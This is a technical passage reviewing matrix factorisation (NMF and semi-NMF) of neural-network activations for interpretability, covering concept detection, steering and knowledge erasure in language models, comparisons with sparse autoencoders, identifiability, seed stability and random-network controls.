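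Intervention tests need adapting too. If the classifier reads only the class token, removing a component from the last layer's patch tokens can't change the prediction, even if the same information mattered in earlier layers. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* calls for deletion tests that take the class token into account, and for methods that trace how attention carries information from the patches to the class token.

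## What factorisation has shown in language models

In a language model, factorisation groups neurons that are active on the same tokens. Early studies mostly inspected the resulting components. Later studies added the components to a running model or removed them from its weights, and compared them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) factorised the hidden states of BERT, a language model with 12 layers. The coefficients were sparse and non-negative, and all layers shared one set of components, so the researchers could follow each component through the model. One component responds to the word "left". At the input it doesn't distinguish the verb from other uses, such as "left hand", but by layer 4 it responds far more strongly to the verb. Other components peak in later layers and match longer patterns, such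 as a string of adjectives or a length in inches followed by its conversion to centimetres.

A classifier that used only the "left" component's coefficient in layer 4 recognised the verb "left" with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. Yun and colleagues describe their result as better than supervised classifiers, but their classifier also learned from labelled examples and only had to handle one word. The result does show that a single component can contain nearly all of the distinction between the verb and other uses of the word.

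*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) is an open-source library that can apply NMF to the activations of MLP neurons. It can place the neurons of all layers side by side in one matrix. It then sets negative activations to zero and runs scikit-learn's NMF. The documentation's example reduces the more than 18,000 MLP neurons of distilgpt2, a small language model, to 32 components. Ecco shows where in the text each component is active, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that component.

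### Semi-NMF on MLP neurons

The most detailed study is *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, which Shafran, Geiger and Geva published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They factorised MLP activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 small. They used semi-NMF, which requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, because the activations can be negative.

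Each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector. The layer multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. If v₁, v₂, … are the output vectors, component j writes to the residual stream in the direction

f_j = H[j, 1] · v₁ + H[j, 2] · v₂ + …

For example, if a component has weights of 2 and −1 on two neurons with output vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), its direction is (2, −1, 1). The mapping from neuron weights to directions is linear, so the layer's reconstructed output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. A component therefore identifies both a group of neurons and the direction they produce together, whereas an SAE trained on the layer's output provides only a direction.

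Other evidence favours starting from the neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller, averaged over four tasks, than circuits made of the individual coordinates of the MLP's output. They suspect this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, while no comparable operation singles out the output's coordinates.

Shafran and colleagues used very little text. They picked 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They factorised the activations on these 200 sentences with 100 to 400 components. Each round of their solver has three steps:

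1. Keep W fixed and compute the best components, H ← (WᵀW + λI)⁻¹WᵀA, where I is the identity matrix and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable.
2. In each component, keep the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values (5% in GPT-2) and set the others to zero.
3. Keep H fixed and update the coefficients, W ← W × √(([AHᵀ]₊ + W[HHᵀ]₋) / ([AHᵀ]₋ + W[HHᵀ]₊)).

Here [M]₊ contains the positive entries of M, and [M]₋ contains the absolute values of its negative entries. Everything under the square root is therefore non-negative, so the update works on data with negative entries, unlike Lee and Seung's.

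Cutting each component to 1% of its neurons makes it much easier to read. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, and each component keeps about 143 of them. But the least-squares step fitted the remaining weights together with the deleted ones, so the remaining weights may no longer be the best fit, and the squared error can rise from one round to the next.

### Detecting and steering concepts

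The detection test measures whether a component responds to new text about its concept. GPT-4o-mini described what the tokens with the highest coefficients had in common, and then wrote five sentences that should activate the component and five neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the component and the activations at each token. They kept the highest value in each sentence and averaged these values over each set of five. The score is

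log(average for activating sentences / average for neutral sentences)

For example, averages of 0.4 and 0.1 give a score of log 4, or 1.39. Over 75% of the components had a positive score. In Llama, the average score fell from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. Semi-NMF generally did as well as or better than Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of SAEs. It also did better than small SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same 200 sentences with the same number of components.

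The steering test measures whether a component can change what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues amplified the component while the model continued the words "I think that". They used seven strengths, each set so that the output diverged from the unchanged model's by a chosen amount. They tried each strength with both signs, because a component may suppress its concept rather than promote it. Eight continuations for each combination of strength and sign gave 112 texts per component.

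GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low (ratings of 2 and 0.5 give 0.8). Each component's score came from its best combination of strength and sign.

The steering test also included difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about a concept. Semi-NMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. But the scores were low. Out of a possible 2, semi-NMF averaged 0.10 in Llama's first layer, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last. The standard deviations were mostly about as large as the averages, so the components differed widely in how well they steered.

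The starting point hardly affected the scores, but starting from k-means cut the average number of iterations from 3,325 to 1,484. Shafran and colleagues report that keeping 1% of the weights was best on both tests. Their results support this for steering, where 1% was best or tied for best in all five Llama layers tested, but for detection, keeping 10% gave a higher average in four of six layers, though the differences were small.

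### How fair the comparison with SAEs is

Neither group of SAEs is ideal for comparison with semi-NMF. The public SAEs have tens of thousands of components per layer, fitted to a very large amount of text. Shafran and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen components, many of which were probably too narrow to recognise in a short continuation. The semi-NMF components were fitted to only 200 sentences, which were written to illustrate clear concepts.

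The small SAEs were trained on the same data as semi-NMF, but SAEs are designed for much larger data sets. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and still found it hard to avoid both components that were active too often and ones that were never active. The results are a good reason to choose semi-NMF when data are scarce, but they don't show which method is better with thousands of components.

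The labels also affect the scores. For semi-NMF, GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels from each component's highest coefficients, while the public SAEs came with labels from Neuronpedia. A vaguer label leads to less suitable test sentences, which lower the detection score of an equally good component. The detection score is also a ratio, so similarities of 0.02 and 0.001 give the same score as 0.4 and 0.02.

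In the later layers, the steering test used labels based on the words that a component's direction makes most and least likely. Amplifying the component promotes some of these words, so it has a better chance of passing the test. Shafran and colleagues labelled the SAE and difference-in-means directions the same way, so this raises every method's scores and doesn't obviously favour semi-NMF. However, difference-in-means had to learn the concepts that semi-NMF and the SAEs had found. If a concept was an odd combination, such as "French cities and wine", a single direction learned from sentences about it may not have captured it well.

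GPT-4o-mini wrote the training sentences, labels and test sentences, and also judged the steered texts. If it tends to use certain stock phrases for a concept, these could help a component at each stage. Shafran and colleagues compared its judgements with human ratings of 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which is good agreement but only covers the judging of steered texts.

Keeping the best of 14 combinations raises every method's scores. If a useless component's scores were random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 14 would average 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Difference-in-means probably benefits less, since its sign is known in advance and only seven of the combinations are likely to help. The best of seven would average 1.35 standard deviations above the mean.

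*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that selection alone can yield effective steering vectors. It uses an SAE to find interpretable directions among existing steering vectors, then filters them. As a control, it replaces the SAE with 16 randomly chosen steering vectors. Some random vectors passed the filter in seven combinations of model and layer, and in five of these they beat difference-in-means. The SAE still beat random selection in six of the seven. Choosing a strength and sign for each component is a milder form of selection than discarding most of the candidates, so its effect is probably smaller. Choosing the strengths and signs on one set of texts and scoring the components on another would remove the doubt about this effect.

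SAEs may also be a weak baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with versions whose parameters are partly frozen. The partly frozen versions still had high automatic interpretability scores, and one matched the fully trained SAEs. An easily labelled component is therefore weak evidence that training discovered something about the model. Shafran and colleagues didn't run a similar control for semi-NMF, such as random groups of neurons that are active on the same sentences. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, supervised methods often beat SAEs at detection and steering when labelled data are available, so difference-in-means is the more demanding comparison.

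### Broad concepts and shared neurons

Shafran and colleagues also factorised the components themselves, H ≈ W₁H₁, and repeated this step to go from 400 components to 200, 100 and 50. They then adjusted all the factors together to reduce the squared error on the original activations. In GPT-2 small, components for single weekdays merged into components for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days in general. Similarly, components for JavaScript and Python merged into one for programming.

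SAEs show the reverse pattern, called feature splitting, in which one component in a small SAE often corresponds to several in a larger one. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting may reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons, rather than a side effect of SAE training.

They chose the examples from the general data set by hand, and any factorisation with fewer components must merge some of the finer ones. They therefore also ran a larger test on 873 sentences, with 500 fine components and then 200 broad ones. They linked each broad component to the fine components that contributed most to it, then amplified each component separately. Coverage is the share of the fine components' ten most strongly promoted tokens that were also among the broad component's top 50. Coverage averaged 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for randomly chosen fine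 components.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP activations and not an artefact of the factorisation, but the random control is too weak to show this. The solver computes each broad component as a weighted sum of fine ones, so a broad component tends to promote many of the tokens that its fine components promote. Even an average of five unrelated fine components could include the top ten tokens of each among its own top 50. A better control would compare the broad components with such averages.

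The days of the week provide stronger evidence, because Shafran and colleagues tested the neurons directly. The seven components for the days shared a core group of neurons, and each also had exclusive neurons. Monday to Friday shared more neurons with one another than with the weekend, and Saturday and Sunday also shared more with each other. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified the core neurons and each day's exclusive neurons separately, again after the words "I think that". The table shows how the logits of the day tokens changed.

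| Neurons amplified | Same day | Other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Only Monday | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Only Tuesday | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only Wednesday | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Only Thursday | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Only Friday | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Only Saturday | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Only Sunday | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Core neurons | +4.7 to +6.0 for all days | |

Each day's exclusive neurons always promoted that day, and they lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. Amplifying Thursday's neurons raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered "Friday" by 0.1, which multiplied the probability of "Thursday" relative to "Friday" by about 100.

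The table covers only weekday tokens, so the core neurons may also promote months or other words about time. It also has no control in which other neurons are amplified. Shafran and colleagues chose units of time because earlier research had found that GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in a regular, circular arrangement. Other groups of related concepts may be represented less regularly.

### Erasing knowledge

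Steering shows that a model responds to a component, but removing the component tests more directly whether the model uses it in ordinary text. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, used semi-NMF to erase knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and uranium, from instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models. For each concept, they factorised the MLP activations of every layer on 300 Wikipedia sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones.

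They kept components whose average coefficient was more than twice as high on tokens found only in the concept sentences as on tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then described each component from its tokens without being given the concept's name, and a separate step checked whether the description matched the concept. Hiding the name was sensible because a model given the name "Harry Potter" will easily connect it with "wizard".

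They removed the directions from the input and output weights of the component's neurons. If v is one neuron's weight vector and f is the direction scaled to unit length, the edit is

v ← v − δ(v · f)f

With f = (1, 0), the weights (3, 4) become (0, 4) at δ = 1 and (−3, 4) at δ = 2. Setting δ = 1 gives the projection that removed the buzzsaw component from the CoinRun network. Suslik and colleagues found that values of δ above 1 often erased more.

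They compared semi-NMF with two other methods. CRISP fine-tunes the model to suppress SAE features related to the concept, and RMU trains it to give random-looking activations on text about the concept. They also combined each method with EMBER, a new method that edits the vectors representing tokens at the model's input (embeddings). The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the concept and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Random guessing on the concept questions would score 25%.

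| | Gemma: concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Llama: concept | Similar topics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 73.3 | 89.2 | 54.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 43.7 | 69.9 | 48.4 | 43.8 | 75.1 | 58.7 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 36.9 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| Semi-NMF + EMBER | 37.7 | 77.8 | 51.0 | 29.1 | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 53.2 | 26.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
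| RMU + EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 51.8 | 22.2 | 81.6 | 62.0 |

Semi-NMF alone erased a good deal of the knowledge about the concept, so the model does depend on the directions it found. But it erased less than either of the other methods and damaged other knowledge more. Its advantage was that the erased knowledge was harder to restore when Suslik and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a few paragraphs about the concept. Llama's accuracy rose to only 35% after semi-NMF with EMBER, compared with 47% for RMU with EMBER and 52% for CRISP with EMBER. Gemma's accuracy also rose by only about 6 points after semi-NMF with EMBER, but it ended at about 44%, slightly above the 42% for CRISP with EMBER.

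Suslik and colleagues suggest that editing specific weights is inherently harder to reverse than fine-tuning. If so, the advantage may come from the type of edit rather than from semi-NMF. A comparison with PISCES, which edits weights directly using SAE features, could help test this. Suslik and colleagues left PISCES out of their main comparison because it is designed for free-form answers and does poorly on multiple-choice questions.

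EMBER provides clearer evidence of what factorisation adds, although it doesn't use semi-NMF. It minimises squared error on the embeddings, allows coefficients of either sign, and keeps only the largest 1% of coefficients for each component, so that each component describes a small group of tokens. It then subtracts the components related to the concept from the embeddings of the concept's tokens.

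On its own, EMBER reduced concept accuracy to 49.4% in Gemma and 45.8% in Llama. Adding random noise to the same embeddings, scaled to the size of EMBER's edits, left accuracy at 62.2% and 76.9%, so the factorisation must have found directions that matter more than random ones. The semi-NMF edits had no similar control.

The edits were fairly specific. After semi-NMF and EMBER had erased Harry Potter from Gemma, the model could still answer a question about Prince Harry. But after Valentine's Day was erased from Llama, it answered a request for a romantic film by repeating the same text over and over. Such failures were more common with words closely tied to the erased concept, and they also occurred with methods that don't change the embeddings.

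### Comparisons at a larger scale

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Shafran and Geva also co-wrote, describes large-scale comparisons with SAEs as still limited. Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 components in their main tests, and say that testing thousands would need more engineering.

One obstacle is the size of the coefficient matrix W, which has a row for every token. With a million tokens and 16,000 components, it has 16 billion entries. An SAE doesn't have to store these, because its encoder can recompute them when needed. A semi-NMF solver could process the tokens in batches, but it would still have to solve for the coefficients of each batch.

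Shafran and colleagues also suggest replacing the multiplicative updates with projected gradient descent, the kind of solver that NMF with output divergence needs. It performed about as well in early trials, and it makes adding terms to the objective easier. Output divergence could be one such term. Their semi-NMF minimises only squared error, and they measure the effect on the model's output afterwards.

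## Do the components belong to the network, the data or the objective?

A factorisation returns k components for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers. The components may reflect what the network computes, regularities in the inputs, or only the constraints and the solver's starting point. A small reconstruction error doesn't show which of these they reflect, because very different components can fit the same activations equally well.

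### When the data determine the components

Suppose two image positions have the activations (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2). The components (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) reconstruct both activations exactly, with coefficients of 2 and 1 at the first position and 1 and 2 at the second. The two activations can also serve as the components, each with a coefficient of 1 at its own position and 0 at the other. Many pairs in between work too, such as (3, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 3). All these factorisations are non-negative, use two components and have zero error.

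Further mixtures of the two parts can narrow this range but never eliminate it. A position that shows one part alone is more useful because it fixes one component. Without subtraction, (1, 1, 0) can only be rebuilt from components that put no weight on neuron 3, and the only such components in the plane that contains these rows are multiples of (1, 1, 0). The other component can still be anything between (0, 1, 1) and (1, 3, 2) until some position shows (0, 1, 1) alone.

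Without such positions, the objective determines which components are chosen. Convex-NMF builds its components from the rows of A, so here it can only return the two rows. An L1 penalty on the coefficients also favours the rows, because with components of unit length the coefficients add up to 7.48 for the rows and 8.49 for the parts. A penalty on non-zero entries in the components favours the parts, because each part has a zero and the rows have none.

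Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, describe the problem geometrically. The non-negative mixtures of k components form a cone, which must contain all the data and stay within the region where no activation is negative. If enough of the data lie on the boundary of that region, where some neurons are at zero, only one cone fits. For example, the rows (2, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 2) contain no zeros, so many cones fit. Donoho and Stodden also give synthetic image collections for which NMF finds the correct parts, where each part has pixels of its own and the images combine the parts in every possible way.

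Separability is a common condition for uniqueness. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), it comes from the analysis of satellite-style images with many colour bands, where researchers assume that every material fills at least one pixel by itself. For activations, W is separable if each component is the only active one in some row, and H is separable if each component has a neuron that no other component uses. If both are separable and the fit is exact, the components are unique up to order and scale.

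In the example, each part has neurons that no other part uses, but no row contains only one part. If the rows are used as the components instead, each component has a row to itself but no exclusive neurons. A user who checks only the fitted coefficients W could therefore find them perfectly separable and still have the wrong parts.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) calls separability of both factors a strong condition that most data sets don't satisfy. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) explains that a weaker condition, the sufficiently scattered condition, also guarantees uniqueness if both factors meet it. The rows must spread widely enough, but no row has to contain only one component. With three components, coefficients in the proportions 3:1:0, in all six orders, are spread widely enough, but those in the proportions 3:2:0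 are not. With two components, the condition is the same as separability.

*Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) argues that both factors are unlikely to meet even this weaker condition in practice, because often only one of them is sparse. Activations have some advantages here, since ReLU produces many exact zeros and each weekday component in GPT-2 Large had exclusive neurons. But neurons that respond to several patterns make exclusive neurons rarer, and a pattern that is active everywhere, such as the average activation, prevents the others from appearing alone.

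These theorems also assume that the product WH equals A and that k equals the rank of A. Neither holds when a few components summarise a layer, so even a matrix with some pure rows may not determine the components. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, attribute NMF's interpretability to its ability to recover the factors that generated the data. That explanation suits a satellite pixel, which is a mixture of materials. A network's layer doesn't compute its activations by adding k fixed parts, so uniqueness would show that the data and the constraints determine the components, but not that the network uses them.

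Pure rows don't make semi-NMF unique when there are two or more components. For any invertible matrix M without negative entries, replacing W with WM and H with M⁻¹H leaves the product unchanged. WM has no negative entries, and semi-NMF allows M⁻¹H to have entries of any sign. With M = [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3], the parts become (2, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 2), which still rebuild the pure row (1, 1, 0), with coefficients of 2/3 and 1/3. Semi-NMF therefore needs a further constraint to be unique. Shafran and colleagues' rule that each component keeps 1% of its neurons may provide one.

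### Rank and starting point

The choice of k changes the components as well as their number. With k = 1, the best component for the two rows above is (1, 2, 1), the sum of the two parts, and the squared error is 1. With k = 3, the parts are no longer unique, even if pure rows make them unique at k = 2. For example, the extra component could be (1, 2, 1) and reduce some of the coefficients of the other two. Agreement across several values of k is therefore useful evidence, but we have no reason to expect a layer to have one correct k.

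Researchers have studied the effect of random starting weights most closely in SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 components each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the components one to one to maximise their average cosine similarity. They counted a component as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

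Only 42% of the components were shared between SAEs, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 components on the larger model Llama 3 8B. The overlap rose with longer training and fell with more components. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than those with a fixed number of active components (TopK SAEs). When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the components in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

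Many of the unshared components were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.1. A clear description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same component.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement, with a component reappearing in about 75% of the other runs on average. The figures aren't directly comparable because this study used a different model, smaller SAEs and a looser matching rule, which required only a similar decoder vector.

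Most of their components reappeared either almost always (stable) or almost never (unstable). Masking stable components damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than masking four times as many unstable ones. They chose the factor of four because unstable components are active less often. The unstable components spanned similar subspaces in every run. This resembles the two-row example, where all solutions lie in the same plane but use different directions in it. For an exact factorisation with k equal to the rank, the data alone determine the plane, so agreement about the plane is not evidence for the components.

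Factorisations look much more stable than SAEs in *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares 2,000 components per method on DINOv2, a vision transformer, and measures stability as the average cosine similarity between matched components from runs with different seeds. The last column gives the highest similarity between any two components of the same run.

| | Variance explained | Stability | Highest similarity within a run |
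|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |

The factorisations are highly stable, but they fit much worse and their components are near-duplicates of one another. The paper estimates that the semi-NMF components cover about 5 directions and the TopK SAE components about 142. If most components point in similar directions, almost any pairing between two runs gives a high similarity.

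Cosine similarity can also be high by chance when all the vectors share a large average. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, but subtracting the common part (10, 0, 0) reduces it to 0. Components from plain NMF are especially prone to this because they have no negative entries. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used for SAEs.

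In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measured this effect on cluster averages of DINOv2 activations. The mean similarity between different averages was 0.298, and it fell to almost zero once they centred the activations. The new method in *Archetypal SAE* requires each component to lie close to mixtures of real activations, and Fel and colleagues credit this constraint with making SAEs as stable as factorisations. Brzozowski and Chung's main criticism is that every run of the method started from the same k-means clusters, so the runs had identical components before training began.

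Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary SAEs the same fixed start. On DINOv2, the distance between two runs dropped from 0.433 to 0.068, well below the 0.243 for the archetypal SAE. When they gave archetypal SAEs different starts on a language model, the runs converged more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. They used one class of images, one layer of one language model and one set of training settings, so the archetypal constraint might still help elsewhere. They didn't test NMF or semi-NMF, but several NMF runs from scikit-learn's SVD start would have the same flaw because they would share a start.

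Stable scores also don't guarantee stable components. Braun and colleagues report that their training runs in three layers of GPT-2 were robust to the random seed, but their SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different components with each seed.

### Structure that the network doesn't use

Even a unique and reproducible set of components may describe the data better than it describes the network. The argument for this has three premises:

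1. A layer's activations are a function of the inputs, so they retain regularities of the inputs, including some that the network never uses.
2. A method that sees only the activations finds components that describe those regularities efficiently.
3. The network's own features are the ones on which its later layers act, and one layer's activations don't reveal which those are.

If all three are true, the components of the activations need not be the network's own features.

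Suppose a network takes two numbers, x and y, and processes them separately. If every point in the data lies on a complicated curve, the activations will lie on a curve too. A factorisation may then find a component for each stretch of the curve, even though no part of the network uses the relation between x and y.

The second premise matters when several descriptions fit. Suppose four neurons respond to blue, red, square and circle, and the inputs are a blue square, a blue circle, a red square and a red circle. The next layer uses colour and shape separately. NMF with k = 4 can reconstruct the activations exactly with either one component per attribute or one per combination. An L1 penalty on the coefficients is lower for the combinations, because with unit-length components each object needs a total coefficient of 1.41 instead of 2. The more efficient description is therefore not the one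 the next layer uses.

Sparse methods don't always produce components that represent combinations of elements. If three elements of one kind and three of another are active together, using a component for each pairing takes nine active components, while using one for each element takes six. In either case, the result depends on the number of active components, not on what the next layer uses.

A small network illustrates the third premise. Three neurons compute max(x, 0), max(x − 1, 0) and max(x − 2, 0), and the next layer adds their activations with weights of 1, 2 and 2. For x = 1, 2 and 3, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and the outputs are 1, 4 and 9. The network therefore computes x² on these inputs, and only the direction (1, 2, 2) affects the output. The best single component of the activations is roughly (1, 0.59, 0.23), whose largest entry belongs to the neuron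 with the smallest output weight.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is to factorise the gradients. In the small network, the gradient of the output is (1, 2, 2) on every input, so factorising the gradient matrix with k = 1 recovers the right direction exactly. This supports Olah and colleagues' proposal to factorise gradients and attributions. Using gradients also means accepting the argument's conclusion, since they contain information about later layers that the activations lack.

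Gradients are less convenient in larger networks, where they vary with the input and the output. One researcher who tried to optimise attributions for sparsity, as part of a project on decomposing weights, found the training brittle and sensitive to its settings. He warned against assuming the same for SAEs, because much else in that project was unusual.

The problem remains when the factorisation uses activations from several layers. If the next layer only rotates the curve in the earlier example, both layers contain the curve, and a coupled factorisation will describe it in both. Methods that predict one layer's activations from another's have the same problem.

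Another reply is that components can be useful without matching the network's own features. If one component represents red squares and another represents red circles, we can still tell that the network represents red, and we can add the effects of the two components to find the effect of red. This may be enough for someone who wants a readable description of what a layer contains. But single neurons also represent the activations completely, so this reply needs separate evidence that components are easier to read or trace than neurons.

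Interventions are the strongest practical evidence that components belong to the network. If removing a component changes the output in the way its name suggests, as in the CoinRun edits, the network must depend on something along that direction. But this can't establish the exact direction. Suppose the next layer reads a direction f, and the component h has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with f. Removing h from an activation that lies along f lowers what the next layer reads by 0.9² = 81%, so h will look like a real feature even though it is only close to one.

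This argument means we can't conclude that a network uses a component just because the factorisation fits well or the component is readable. Factorising activations may still be useful, because networks learn from data, so some regularities in the data will also be features of the network.

### Randomly initialised networks

A direct way to test the first premise is to factorise the activations of a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one set of copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In others, they randomised everything except the embeddings or used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained models a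 new random vector in place of each token, even when a token was repeated.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 components, then tried to use each description to tell texts with correctly marked tokens from texts with incorrectly marked ones. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. But in the smallest models, the randomised copies scored lower than the trained ones.

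Another measure, the variety of tokens each component responds to, separated the trained models from the randomised ones better. In the trained models, components from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the randomised models most components responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. A component that responds to a single word is easy to describe, but it may come straight from the input. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't show that SAEs have found what a network has learned, not that SAEs miss it.

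A short calculation explains why the same problem affects factorisation. Suppose the inputs to a layer have an exact factorisation W₀H₀, where W₀ contains the coefficients and H₀ the components. If the layer multiplies them by a weight matrix M, the result is

W₀H₀M = W₀(H₀M)

The coefficients W₀ are the same whatever M is. Semi-NMF allows the new components H₀M to have any signs, so W₀ is still an exact solution after a random layer. The activation function makes the NMF case less simple, but the same effect is easy to see in images. A convolutional layer gives identical activations to identical patches, even with random weights, so a component map that neatly outlines a plain blue sky is not evidence of learning.

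*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* provides another control by freezing some SAE parameters at random values. These partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts with single components, and 0.73 against 0.72 at changing specific facts by editing components. The editing result suggests that even a successful edit may not require learned components.

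The same paper tests SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, each of the four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three types recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### What carries over to NMF and semi-NMF

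The random-network control applies to both methods with little change, since it varies the activations but not how they are decomposed. The artificial data are relevant too, because both methods also minimise squared error, and rare patterns contribute little to it.

The seed results carry over less directly. A factorisation with 25 components has far fewer ways to differ between runs than an SAE with 32,768, so one shouldn't expect the same share of its components to disappear from one run to the next. But without further constraints, every semi-NMF solution has alternatives with exactly the same squared error. If runs agree, the solver, the starting point or an added penalty must be the reason.

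Random components are a weaker control for small factorisations. The SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had 32 times as many components as dimensions, so every activation had some random directions close to it. If variance is spread evenly over all directions in a layer of 512 neurons, the best fit with 25 random directions captures only about 5% of it. Almost any fitted factorisation will beat that. A harder control uses k randomly chosen rows of A as the components and solves only for W, since these rows are patterns that occur in the activations.

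### Judging a custom objective

A good score on the quantity a factorisation minimises shows that the solver works, but it doesn't show that the components are more faithful to the network. Suppose two objectives differ only in that one includes a term for output divergence. If both solvers find their best solutions, the objective with that term is guaranteed to give a divergence at least as low on the inputs used for the fit.

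In an extreme case, where a linear layer turns the activations into scores for ten classes, the ten rows of its weight matrix can serve as the components. If coefficients can be positive or negative, these components preserve all ten scores for any activations, even random noise, so the output divergence is zero. Yet they contain only the last layer's weights, which were already available, and no information about which patterns occur in the activations.

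Comparing two objectives requires a measure that neither of them includes. FACE, for instance, has an advantage on insertion and deletion scores because they depend on the accuracy of predictions that its objective is designed to preserve. Plain NMF has the same advantage when the measure is squared error.

### A fair test

A comparison between a custom objective and squared error could proceed as follows:

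1. Set some inputs aside before fitting. Fit H on the others, then keep it fixed and compute the coefficients of the held-out inputs from their activations alone.
2. Give both methods the same matrix, the same constraints, the same k and the same number of starts. Repeat the comparison at several values of k.
3. Run each method from at least five independent random starts. Centre the components before matching them across runs, and compare the similarities with those between random rows of A.
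4. Repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random weights of the same mean and variance.
5. Intervene on the components in a way that the objective didn't anticipate, and make random changes of the same size for comparison.

Held-out inputs matter more for a custom objective than for squared error, because a flexible objective can fit quirks of a particular sample. Comparing methods at the same number of components, k, matters because almost every measure improves as k grows. If one method uses many components at each position and the other only a few, it helps to match the number used per position too.

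Components from the trained network and its random copy can be compared by their columns of W, which refer to the same inputs in both cases. Their rows of H can't be compared, because neuron 5 in one network does not correspond to neuron 5 in the other. If the objective uses the network's output, a better control is to keep the trained activations and shuffle the gradients between inputs, because such an objective has little meaning when the predictions are random. If the components score just as well with shuffled gradients, the information about individual inputs in the gradients made no difference.

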